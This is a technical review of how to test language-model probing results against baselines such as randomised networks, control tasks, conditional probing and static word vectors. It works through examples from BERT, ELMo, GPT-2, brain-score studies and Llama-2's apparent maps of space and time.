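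Randomising the embeddings as well removes the learned associations, so "soup" and "broth" get unrelated vectors. Each vocabulary item still has its own vector, however, and a probe can use these vectors to learn a word list. In the study by Li and colleagues, an MLP probe on a fully randomised GPT-2 got 47.9% of parts of speech right, compared with 12.6% for the majority guess and 94.0% for the same probe on the trained GPT-2. A fully randomised network therefore controls only for token identity, and a probe on a trained model can beat it using only the associations stored in the trained embeddings.

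### The randomised-network test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

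One randomised network might score unusually high or low by luck. The paper's solution is to make B of them, run the whole analysis on each and compute a Monte Carlo p-value:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 randomised networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The extra 1 in both numbers counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with B randomised networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). That is the lowest possible p-value: 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100.

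With a single randomised network, the minimum is 0.5. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) runs its method for finding interpretable features on one randomised copy of each of three models. Randomisation lowered the average score from 0.801 to 0.608 in Qwen 3.5-4B and from 0.844 to 0.679 in Mistral 7B. These are large differences, but one copy doesn't show how much the scores vary between randomised networks.

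*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, using 100 randomised versions of the model for comparison. For sentiment, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the hidden states within each sentence and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. They were not significantly better than probes on the randomised networks at any layer, although the gap grew in the later layers.

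For part of speech, they probed the individual tokens of 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, the only layers where it was significantly higher than in the randomised networks. The paper points out that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the tokens.

Despite the sentiment result, BERT's hidden states may contain information about sentiment beyond the words themselves. Each probe was trained on only about 900 sentences, which may have been too few to detect it. The result is also weak evidence about newer models. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, hidden states from more recent models clearly beat word counts on sentiment, though word counts are an easier baseline in some ways.

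The number of layers also matters, because a researcher who tests all twelve in BERT has twelve chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, which gives 0.0042. With 100 randomised networks the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could pass. At least 239 randomised networks would be needed. Another option is to compare the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each randomised one, which takes only a single test and so needs fewer randomised networks.

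A low p-value also doesn't mean a large effect. In the place-name test, the final layers of the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised networks, yet *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. The randomised networks' scores varied little, so even a small improvement equalled many standard deviations.

The paper suggests several other comparisons, two of which are of little use for testing a linear probe. Randomly rotating the hidden states preserves all distances and angles, so an ordinary linear probe gets the same score as before. Shuffling the labels among the texts breaks any link between labels and words, so beating this baseline shows only that the probe is better than chance.

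### Control tasks and selectivity

An older method keeps the trained network and randomises the labels, but gives every occurrence of a word the same label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part of speech. They gave each distinct word in a large collection of news text one of 45 tags at random. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence, for example. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

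selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied it to ELMo, the older network that Ethayarajh also studied. For comparison, they ran ELMo's input word vectors through untrained layers.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
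| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The MLP probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Making the MLP's hidden layer much smaller raised its selectivity to 16.6 and reduced its accuracy by almost nothing. Dropout, the most common way to keep such probes simple, didn't improve selectivity.

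Hewitt and Liang argue, based on selectivity, that ELMo's second layer adds more than accuracy alone suggests. The untrained layers came within a point of the trained ones in accuracy, but words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there must get its accuracy from something other than word identity.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. People have to learn word by word that "dog" is a noun. They also point out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. It returns the tag a word had in the training data and gives unfamiliar words the most common tag. A researcher who picks probes for high selectivity is picking probes that are bad at this lookup. They add that control tasks are unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb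 in real sentences but has only one tag in a control task.

Pimentel and colleagues would use the most accurate probe available, however complex, but they accept that this has an odd consequence. BERT's hidden states contain all the information in the original sentence, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about BERT. Researchers want to know how easily a simple probe can extract the information, and they say that nobody has a good definition of that ease.

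The objection works against selectivity as a way of choosing probes. It is weaker against token-identity baselines, because the probe can memorise words from both the hidden states and the baseline. Memorisation raises both scores, so the increment is what the hidden states add beyond it.

Li and colleagues found a further problem: accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. Their linear probe scored 48.8% on the control task with hidden states from a trained GPT-2 and 35.8% with those from a randomised one. Control accuracy depends partly on how easy it is to tell words apart in the hidden states, so selectivity reflects both the probe and the network.

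In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) show that selectivity and the measure preferred by Pimentel and colleagues have very similar errors if both use the same loss function. They conclude that the two should favour similar probes, but their experiments support this only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.16 in three languages.

Another way to stop a probe from memorising words is to test it on words it hasn't seen. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, probe for how many times a letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in both the training and the test data. They argue that this makes control tasks unnecessary. They are right about memorised word lists, which don't help with new words, but separating the words doesn't rule out associations stored in the embeddings. If the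 embedding of an unseen token already reflects its spelling, a probe can read the count at layer 0, and only an embedding baseline can test for that.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Most mistakes in building a baseline make it weaker, which makes the layers of the language model look more important than they are.

The baseline should pool the same tokens as the hidden states, in the same way. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, averages each story's hidden states from the 50th token onwards, following an earlier study of Claude. A matching baseline averages the embeddings of those same tokens. A baseline that used only the last token would miss nearly all of the story's words. The matching baseline still omits the first 49 tokens, although in a GPT-style model the later hidden states can contain information from them.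 A second baseline that averages the embeddings of the whole story would show whether this omission matters.

A token-identity baseline for names needs to include every token in the name. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names in the datasets that Barenholtz used, typically into three tokens. When predicting a historical figure's year of death from Llama-2-7B's embeddings, the last token's embedding gave an R-squared of 0.31, while the average over all the name's tokens gave 0.52. A researcher who used only the last token as a baseline would have attributed to the network's layers an R-squared gain of 0.21 that came from averaging the embeddings.

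The baseline and the model also need to be tested on the same items. In Barenholtz's study, only 63% of the historical figures and 89% of the places had a Wikipedia2Vec vector, and those places were easier for every method. Llama-2-7B's R-squared for latitude was 0.89 on the places with a vector and 0.70 on the rest. Scoring the entity vectors on the places they cover and Llama on all places would have favoured the baseline. Barenholtz trained and scored every method on the shared items.

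The amount of training data has a similar effect. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUC of a word-count baseline for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000, so a baseline trained on too few labels can look much worse than it would with more. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares several ways of detecting environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. Its linear probes originally had 1,600 training sentences at a time, while a competing method had 1,000. To make the comparison fair, the researchers reran the probe with the other method's 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences.

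The trained and randomised networks also have to be tested with the same type of probe. On the fully randomised GPT-2, Li and colleagues' MLP probe scored 9 points higher on part of speech than their linear probe. If a study used an MLP probe on the trained network and a linear probe on the randomised one, those 9 points would look like evidence of learning.

Matched probes may need different settings. Ridge regression, a common linear probe for numerical properties, adds a penalty of λ‖w‖² to discourage large weights. If embeddings are a tenth as long as hidden states, the probe needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions, and the penalty is a hundred times as high. A value of λ that suits the hidden states could therefore make the baseline perform badly. Barenholtz picks λ separately for each representation, using only training data. Other choices can also be made separately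 for the baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several word-count classifiers and reported the best one, which makes its probe's clear lead more convincing.

Some studies clean up their vectors before analysing them. In the emotion studies, the researchers run emotionally neutral text through the model and find the principal components p₁, p₂, … that together explain half of the variance. They then remove these from each emotion vector v:

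v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

Removing the neutral-text components is meant to remove variation unrelated to emotion. For a baseline, the researcher has to recompute these components from the baseline's own vectors for the neutral text. Components from layer 31 may mean nothing among the embeddings, so removing them could delete useful information and leave the unrelated variation in place. Hollowell repeats the clean-up at each layer. Barenholtz recomputes it for each set of word vectors, and the same 50% rule removes 8 components from GloVe, 11 from Word2Vec and 12 from fastText. Barenholtz also finds the components from training topics only, so that no information from the test data leaks into the probe.

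Hidden states usually have thousands of dimensions, while standard word vectors have 300. A linear probe can score higher with more dimensions, even on new items. Barenholtz checks for this by reducing the hidden states to 300 principal components, again using only training data. For Llama-2-7B, R-squared for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, so the extra dimensions explain little of the model's lead over word vectors on latitude. A large drop would have been harder to interpret, because the discarded directions can still hold readable information, as in the two-word example with "bank" and "tree".

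The last rule is to choose the layer without looking at the test results. Suppose a network has 32 layers that would all score 0.70 on unlimited data, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the 32 will score about 0.74 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. The embedding baseline has only one layer, so its score is not inflated this way. Barenholtz sets aside a fifth of the training data, picks the layer that does best on it, retrains the probe on all the training data and scores it once on the test data. Hollowell avoids the problem by fixing the main layer in advance at two-thirds of the network's depth, as in the original study of Claude.

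## How is the contribution of context measured?

The simplest way to measure what context adds is to subtract the baseline's score from the hidden states' score. This difference can badly misstate context's contribution when the two get different items right.

Suppose a researcher uses probes to predict the part of speech of 1,000 word occurrences. In 800 of them, the word has only one possible label. The other 200 are ambiguous words such as "love", which are nouns half of the time and verbs the other half. A probe given only the word gets all 800 unambiguous cases and half of the ambiguous ones right, so it scores 90%. A probe given the hidden states gets all 200 ambiguous cases right but only 500 of the others, perhaps because later layers have made the word itself harder to recover, so it scores 70%.

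| What the probe sees | Unambiguous, right out of 800 | Ambiguous, right out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 800 | 100 | 90% |
| Hidden state only | 500 | 200 | 70% |
| Both | 800 | 200 | 100% |

Subtraction gives −20 points, even though the hidden states contain exactly the information that the word lacks. A probe with access to both gets everything right, an increment of 10 points over the word alone.

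Even a linear probe can combine the word with the hidden state, by adding a score based on each for every label. An unambiguous word can contribute such a large score for its one label that a mistaken hidden state can't outweigh it. "Love" contributes equal scores for noun and verb, so the choice between them depends on the hidden state.

### Probing both together

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this idea into a general method. They train two probes and take the difference:

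Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

B is the baseline vector and h is the hidden state. The brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end. The 0 is a vector of zeros as long as h, which keeps the number of inputs the same but gives the probe no information. Any other constant would also work, as would a second probe on B alone. Perf is the probe's performance on new data. Plain subtraction, in the same notation, is Perf(h) − Perf(B).

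A probe trained on both h and the baseline vector can learn to use only h. With enough training data, it should therefore do at least as well as a probe trained on h alone, so conditional probing should never give a lower figure than plain subtraction.

Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits. They define the uncertainty that remains about a label Y, once a probe has seen R, as

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that any probe in V can reach

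where V is a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The conditional gain is then H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h). In the example with 1,000 words, the word leaves one bit of uncertainty in each ambiguous case and none in the rest, which averages 0.2 bits. The word and the hidden state together leave none, so the gain is 0.2 bits. Unlike accuracy, bits also register when a hidden state makes the probe more confident in an answer it already had right.

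The researchers applied the method to ELMo and to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, using linear probes and each model's own layer 0 as the baseline. For part of speech, plain subtraction gives 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap. Much of the second layer's apparent weakness therefore arises because the probe recovers less of the information that was already in the input vectors. Hewitt and Liang had suspected something like this in their work on control tasks.

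Conditional probing shows that in RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information already available at layer 0 fades in the later layers, but the information that the embeddings can't supply persists much deeper into the network. Plain subtraction makes part-of-speech information appear to fade overall, so a falling probe score in the late layers is poor evidence that a model is losing contextual information.

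The method made less difference for other properties. The gap between ELMo's two layers shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 bits for grammatical relations, and RoBERTa's results for named entities and sentiment stayed the same. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional figure is slightly lower than the plain one (0.17 against 0.18), which would be impossible with ideal probes. But a probe with twice as many inputs can overfit, and errors of this kind are likely to be larger when there are few labelled examples.

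### What an ideal probe would find

A year earlier, Pimentel and colleagues had measured the gain over the word with what they call control functions. A control function strips the context from a hidden state R in two steps. It works out which word R belongs to, then looks up a fixed vector for that word, such as its fastText vector. If c(R) is the result and T is the label, the gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

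Here H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once R is known, and the mutual information I(T; R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about the label.

This subtraction is valid in theory because R determines the word. R therefore contains everything that c(R) does, and the gain equals what R adds to c(R). This holds even though the hidden states in the example with 1,000 words do worse than the word. Mutual information assumes an ideal probe, which would recover the word from the hidden state and look up its label.

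The same assumption is why a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT itself. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information. For a sentence S and any function f,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A language model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If different sentences also always produce different hidden states, the sentence can be recovered from the hidden state, and the two contain the same amount of information about the label. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that this condition holds, and the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues later supported this assumption. An ideal probe would therefore find the same gain in a trained network as in an untrained one.

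Hewitt and colleagues reply with an example about encryption. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable original, because mutual information doesn't account for the work of decryption, but the original is more useful. If the probe must belong to a limited family, a network's layers can create *usable* information by making a property easier to read. This is one way to define the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues wanted, and they had already mentioned the theory behind it.

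Real probes also fall short of ideal ones, by different amounts for different inputs:

estimated gain = true gain + baseline probe's shortfall − hidden-state probe's shortfall

The estimated gain can be negative even though the true gain can't. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. BERT's estimated gain over fastText for part of speech was still −0.13 bits in Turkish and −0.06 in Finnish, although the Finnish probes had over 160,000 training words. The Turkish estimate is therefore off by at least 0.13 bits, and positive estimates of that size need equal caution.

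### Removing what the baseline predicts

Residualisation approaches the problem from the other side, by removing from the hidden states whatever the baseline can predict. Barenholtz does this in four steps:

1. Collect the baseline vectors S and the hidden states A for the same items.
2. Using only the training items, fit a linear map M that predicts A from S. This step doesn't use the labels.
3. Split every hidden state into a predicted part and a remainder: A = SM + (A − SM). If one of the numbers in a hidden state is 7 and the map predicts 6, the predicted part is 6 and the remainder is 1.
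4. Train a new probe on each part and score both on the test items.

The part that the map predicts from the baseline only recombines the baseline's numbers, so a linear probe can't get more from it than from the baseline. Barenholtz treats this part as a check on the fit. The remainder matters more, because a probe that succeeds on it has found something the map couldn't predict.

With ordinary linear regression and plenty of data, the remainder is uncorrelated with the baseline, and the scores follow a simple rule:

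R²(remainder) = R²(baseline and hidden state together) − R²(baseline)

If the baseline alone scores 0.50 and the two together score 0.75, the remainder must score 0.25. Conditional probing measures the same quantity in bits instead of R-squared. A high score for the baseline and a low score for the remainder are therefore a single finding. Barenholtz's results for places and dates roughly fit this rule, since removing the predicted part eliminated most of the probes' accuracy.

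Removing anything from a hidden state might hurt a probe, so Barenholtz adds two controls. The variance-matched control deletes enough random directions from the hidden states to remove the same share of their variance as the original removal. If this hurt the probe just as much, the damage would come from the size of the removal, not from the word vectors. The shuffled control repeats the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong items, so Paris might get the vector for Lagos. If this hurt the probe, the regression itself would be causing the damage.

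Both controls are fairly easy to pass. Mismatched vectors predict almost nothing about new items, so the shuffled control removes very little from those items. The variance-matched control removes much more, but a property such as latitude may be readable from many directions, and deleting some of them at random leaves the others.

A linear split can also miss structure that the two representations share. Suppose the baseline is a single number that is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the hidden state is the square of that number, which is 1, 0 or 1. The best-fitting straight line is flat and predicts 2/3 every time. The remainder is 1/3, −2/3 or 1/3, which still shows whether the baseline was 0. A probe that succeeds on this remainder appears to have found something contextual, though the hidden state depends only on the token. An MLP can make this sort of nonlinear change without attention.

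Conditional probing with linear probes has the same weakness. One solution for single words is to give each vocabulary item its own input in the baseline, as Pimentel and colleagues do in one version of their control function. The baseline probe can then learn any label for any word in the training data, however the labels relate to the embeddings.

The opposite error is harder to avoid. In the earlier example, the baseline scores 0.50, and the baseline and hidden state together score 0.75. Suppose the hidden state alone scores 0.70. The hidden state then adds 0.25 to the baseline, the baseline adds 0.05 to the hidden state, and the remaining 0.45 is available from either. Both methods assign this shared part to the baseline. But in "She paid the cheque into the bank", both the word "bank" and the words around it suggest finance. The network may have used either or both, and no regression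 on its hidden states can determine which.

### A case from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had the same problem when using a language model's hidden states to predict the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. They call the quality of the prediction a brain score. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, accounted for all the explainable variance (the variance that isn't noise) in one set of fMRI scans. They took this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting the next word.

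Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the data. Participants had read short passages, with one scan after each sentence. The 2021 study had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so neighbouring sentences often ended up in different sets. Brain activity at nearby moments tends to be similar whatever a person is reading. With the shuffled data, features that recorded only which sentences were close together in time outperformed GPT2-XL.

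Feghhi and colleagues therefore kept each passage whole and used nested regression. They started with simple features, then added more complex ones in stages to see how much each addition improved the prediction. For each stage, the table shows the R-squared of the best combination of features that includes the newly added ones. The values are low because single scans are noisy.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
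|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| + static word vectors | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| + vectors for word senses | 0.0260 | 0.0398 |
| + sentence structure | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| + GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |

In the second experiment, sentence length, position and static word vectors predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. In the first, GPT2-XL kept a clear lead. To measure the overlap, Feghhi and colleagues use

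share accounted for = 1 − [R²(M and GPT2-XL together) − R²(M)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

where M is the set of simpler features. For length, position and static vectors, the share is 81% in the first experiment and 90% in the second. (They calculate it for each participant, using the best combination of features for each small volume of the brain, so the averages in the table don't reproduce it exactly.) These static vectors came from a transformer, and the researchers had replaced pronouns in the text with the words they stood for, which takes some context. With GloVe vectors and the original pronouns, the shares were 85% and 90%.

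An untrained GPT2-XL had also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, but sentence length and position accounted for at least 98% of its score. Some researchers had taken its performance as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like. The untrained layers give the numbers in each token's vector a slightly positive average, and Feghhi and colleagues summed the vectors over each sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. A randomised network can therefore carry information about length and position as well as which tokens occurred.

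The 2024 paper also covered two other datasets, and the same group has since tested many more models and methods on all three in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026). Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues find that position, word rate (the number of words per scan) and, where they help, GloVe vectors account for over 80% of GPT2-XL's score in each dataset. They limit this conclusion to these datasets. In one of them, GPT2-XL predicts almost nothing, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and gives an unstable result. Static word vectors on their own still scored below every contextual model in all three. Studies with longer and more natural stories often find that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better.

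The newest reply, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), analysed scans of 112 people who listened to one such story, *The Little Prince*, in English, Mandarin or French. Because of the earlier problem with shuffled data, the study tested on entire ten-minute runs. In all three languages, fastText predicted brain activity at least as well as the last layer of a multilingual BERT.

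For English, they also fitted BERT's layer 0 and layer 12 together. Layer 12 added significantly to layer 0 in 46 of 416 brain regions, while layer 0 added significantly to layer 12 in none. So the hidden states contained something that BERT's embeddings lacked, even though their total score was no higher than fastText's. Some of it may still be word associations, because the joint regression used layer 0 as its baseline, and fastText was a stronger baseline. But BERT was given only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, so a longer context might have added more.

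### Stating how much the baseline explains

"The baseline explains most of the effect" can mean several things. In the first brain experiment, the simple features score 0.0248 and GPT2-XL scores 0.0315, a ratio of 79%. Feghhi and colleagues give 72% for the same comparison because they calculate the ratio for each participant and then average. Their formula for the overlap gives 81%. The 72% has a standard error of 9 points, so with nine participants a 95% interval runs from about 51% to 94%, and its lower end is barely high enough to support "most".

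A ratio of scores can also make a large contribution from context look small. Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of places from Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors and from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. R-squared was 0.79 for the entity vectors and 0.90 for Llama's hidden states.

- **Ratio of scores:** 0.79 / 0.90 = 88%. The baseline does nearly as well as the model.
- **Share of the remaining variance:** the baseline leaves 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 unexplained, and 0.11 / 0.21 = 52%. The model accounts for about half of what the baseline misses.

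Both descriptions are correct, and a reader needs both. The choice between them matters even more in Pimentel and colleagues' results for English grammatical relations. Without any information about the words, the uncertainty is 4.48 bits. FastText reduces it to 1.00 bits and BERT to 0.45. BERT's gain of 0.55 bits over fastText is 12% of the original uncertainty, the figure the researchers emphasise, but 55% of the uncertainty that remained after fastText.

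For accuracy and AUC, the ratio of the baseline's score to the model's should use only the part of each score above chance. If the baseline has an AUC of 0.80 and the model has 0.90, the baseline achieves 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, of the model's improvement over the chance level of 0.50. Dividing the raw scores would give 89%.

The interval for the difference between Llama and the entity vectors runs from 0.07 to 0.24. Barenholtz calculated it by repeatedly drawing countries at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the difference each time. Drawing individual places would probably have given an interval that was too narrow, because a probe that puts one French town in the wrong part of the world is likely to misplace other French towns too.

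If Llama's score stayed at 0.90, a difference of 0.07 would put the baseline at 0.83 and a difference of 0.24 would put it at 0.66. The baseline's score would then be between 73% and 92% of Llama's, and Llama's share of the remaining variance would be between 41% and 71%. These ranges are approximate because Llama's score also varies. Exact ranges would require recalculating both scores and both percentages in every random draw. The difference of 0.11 is simply Llama's score minus the baseline's. A probe on the entity vectors and hidden states together might score above 0.90, which would make the increment over the baseline larger.

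## Are maps and timelines already present in the words?

Ordinary text contains a good deal of geographical information, even when it isn't describing where places are. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) reconstructed a rough map of the United States from newspaper articles. They used latent semantic analysis, an early way of making word vectors that compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 50 large cities. A scaling program then used these similarities, without any coordinates, to arrange the cities in two dimensions so that similar cities lay close together.

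The resulting positions correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students marked the same cities on paper, their average positions had a correlation of 0.56, although their latitudes and longitudes, taken separately, matched the real ones much better than the newspapers' did. A map made only from similarities has no orientation, because swapping north and south leaves every distance the same.

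*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) mentions a later study that used which words occur together in *The Lord of the Rings* to predict the coordinates of even fictional places, those in Middle-earth.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared word vectors with early transformers. They trained probes on the coordinates of 3,527 cities and compared each probe's average error with that of the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates. When the probe was a small neural network, Word2Vec reduced the error by 66.6%, more than any of the five transformers. The best transformer, a large version of BERT, reduced it by 58.5%. With a linear probe, the large BERT reduced the error by 55.5% and Word2Vec by 49.8%. The average errors were still 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the probes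 tended to place cities on the right continent but not much more precisely than that.

### Why word vectors contain maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, have an explanation for these maps. They assume, and confirm on real text, that how often two such words occur together depends on how far apart they are in space or time:

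P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, P(i) and P(j) are how often each word occurs overall, and C is some function of distance. Methods such as Word2Vec compress a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than expected by chance. A made-up example with three towns along a road shows how one can recover positions from such a table.

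| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| East | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The main components of the word vectors are the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that change only in size when the table multiplies them. If M is the table, one of these patterns is v = (−1, 0, 1):

Mv = (−1 + 0.25, −0.5 + 0.5, −0.25 + 1) = (−0.75, 0, 0.75) = 0.75v

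One of the numbers in each town's vector is proportional to the town's position along the road, so a linear probe can recover the position.

With more places, the components become waves of different lengths, and the probe has to add several to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues derive these waves mathematically and find them both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of language models. The months form a circle, and still do when the researchers delete every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

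One would therefore expect any model trained on text to contain some kind of map. The open question is how much a language model's layers improve on it.

### The claim about Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They gathered six datasets, which included names of places around the world, names of historical figures, and news headlines. They ran each name or headline through Llama-2, a family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token.

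At 60% of the network's depth, R-squared was between 0.88 and 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the year a historical figure died. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, and probes mostly generalised to kinds of places they hadn't been trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that modern language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They added that a map and a timeline are not in themselves a causal model of the world.

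Gurnee and Tegmark probed from layer 1 onward, so their results don't show how much of the map was already in the embeddings. This matters because about a quarter of the place names in the world dataset include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". They moved the state to the front to avoid probing at the word "Iowa" itself, but attention can still copy that information to the last token.

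Gurnee and Tegmark knew about the earlier research, but objected that most of it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and that Liétard and colleagues had tested only small models. These are reasons to expect better results from Llama-2, but they don't show how well word vectors would do on the same 39,585 places.

Some readers raised this point at the time. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, thought the result was not very surprising because Word2Vec already encoded geographic relationships. Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but argued that a correlation with space or time isn't a model of the world.

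### The same names without a language model

Barenholtz reran the analysis with static word vectors on two of the six datasets, the 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, using the original training and test split. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors. These values are roughly half to three-quarters of those Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2-7B.

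The next table compares several representations on the names that GloVe covers. The within-country correlation measures how well a probe orders places inside each country, after subtracting the country's average from both the predictions and the true values.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 |
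| Llama-2-7B's token embeddings, averaged | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer on validation data | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer on validation data | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 |

Llama's lead over GloVe is much too large to be due to chance. Using the average of Llama's input embeddings as the baseline instead of GloVe barely narrows the gap, so most of the lead comes from how Llama's layers process the name.

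To see what a probe could be using in GloVe, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are more similar to the names of places in one part of the world than another. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those further west are closer to "ucla" and "anaheim", and those in the south are closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". The correlations between similarity and location reach 0.45, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

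The signal also extends beyond the most obvious words. Deleting the directions spanned by country names lowers GloVe's R-squared for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as deleting directions spanned by comparable random words, but most of the original 0.47 remains.

Probes on Llama's hidden states rely heavily on information that is also in the static vectors. When Barenholtz removed everything the static vectors could linearly predict from the hidden states, R-squared fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for year of death. The removed part made up a third or less of the hidden states' variance. Controls with random directions and mismatched vectors had almost no effect.

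### Countries and provinces

The last row of the table comes from an oracle that is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. It predicts the same coordinates for Marseille and Lille, yet it beats Llama-2-7B. About 96% of the variation in latitude lies between countries, so recognising the country is almost enough to get a high R-squared on this dataset.

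Gurnee and Tegmark recognized this problem. A model might have a separate feature for membership in each country but no information about where the countries are. A probe could then learn from its training labels that the "France" feature corresponds to 46 degrees north, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model.

Barenholtz concludes that Llama's advantage comes mostly from getting the country right, because every representation orders places poorly within countries. Llama's within-country correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 are low, but they probably understate what its hidden states contain, since a probe trained on the whole world minimises its total error, and almost all of that error is between countries.

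One of Barenholtz's own tests supports this. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's hidden states that was linearly predictable from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. R-squared dropped to about 0.01, but the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Both results can hold because only about 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for 0.55², or about 30%, of that 4%, which is an R-squared of only 0.012. A model could therefore order places within countries fairly well while barely raising the overall R-squared.

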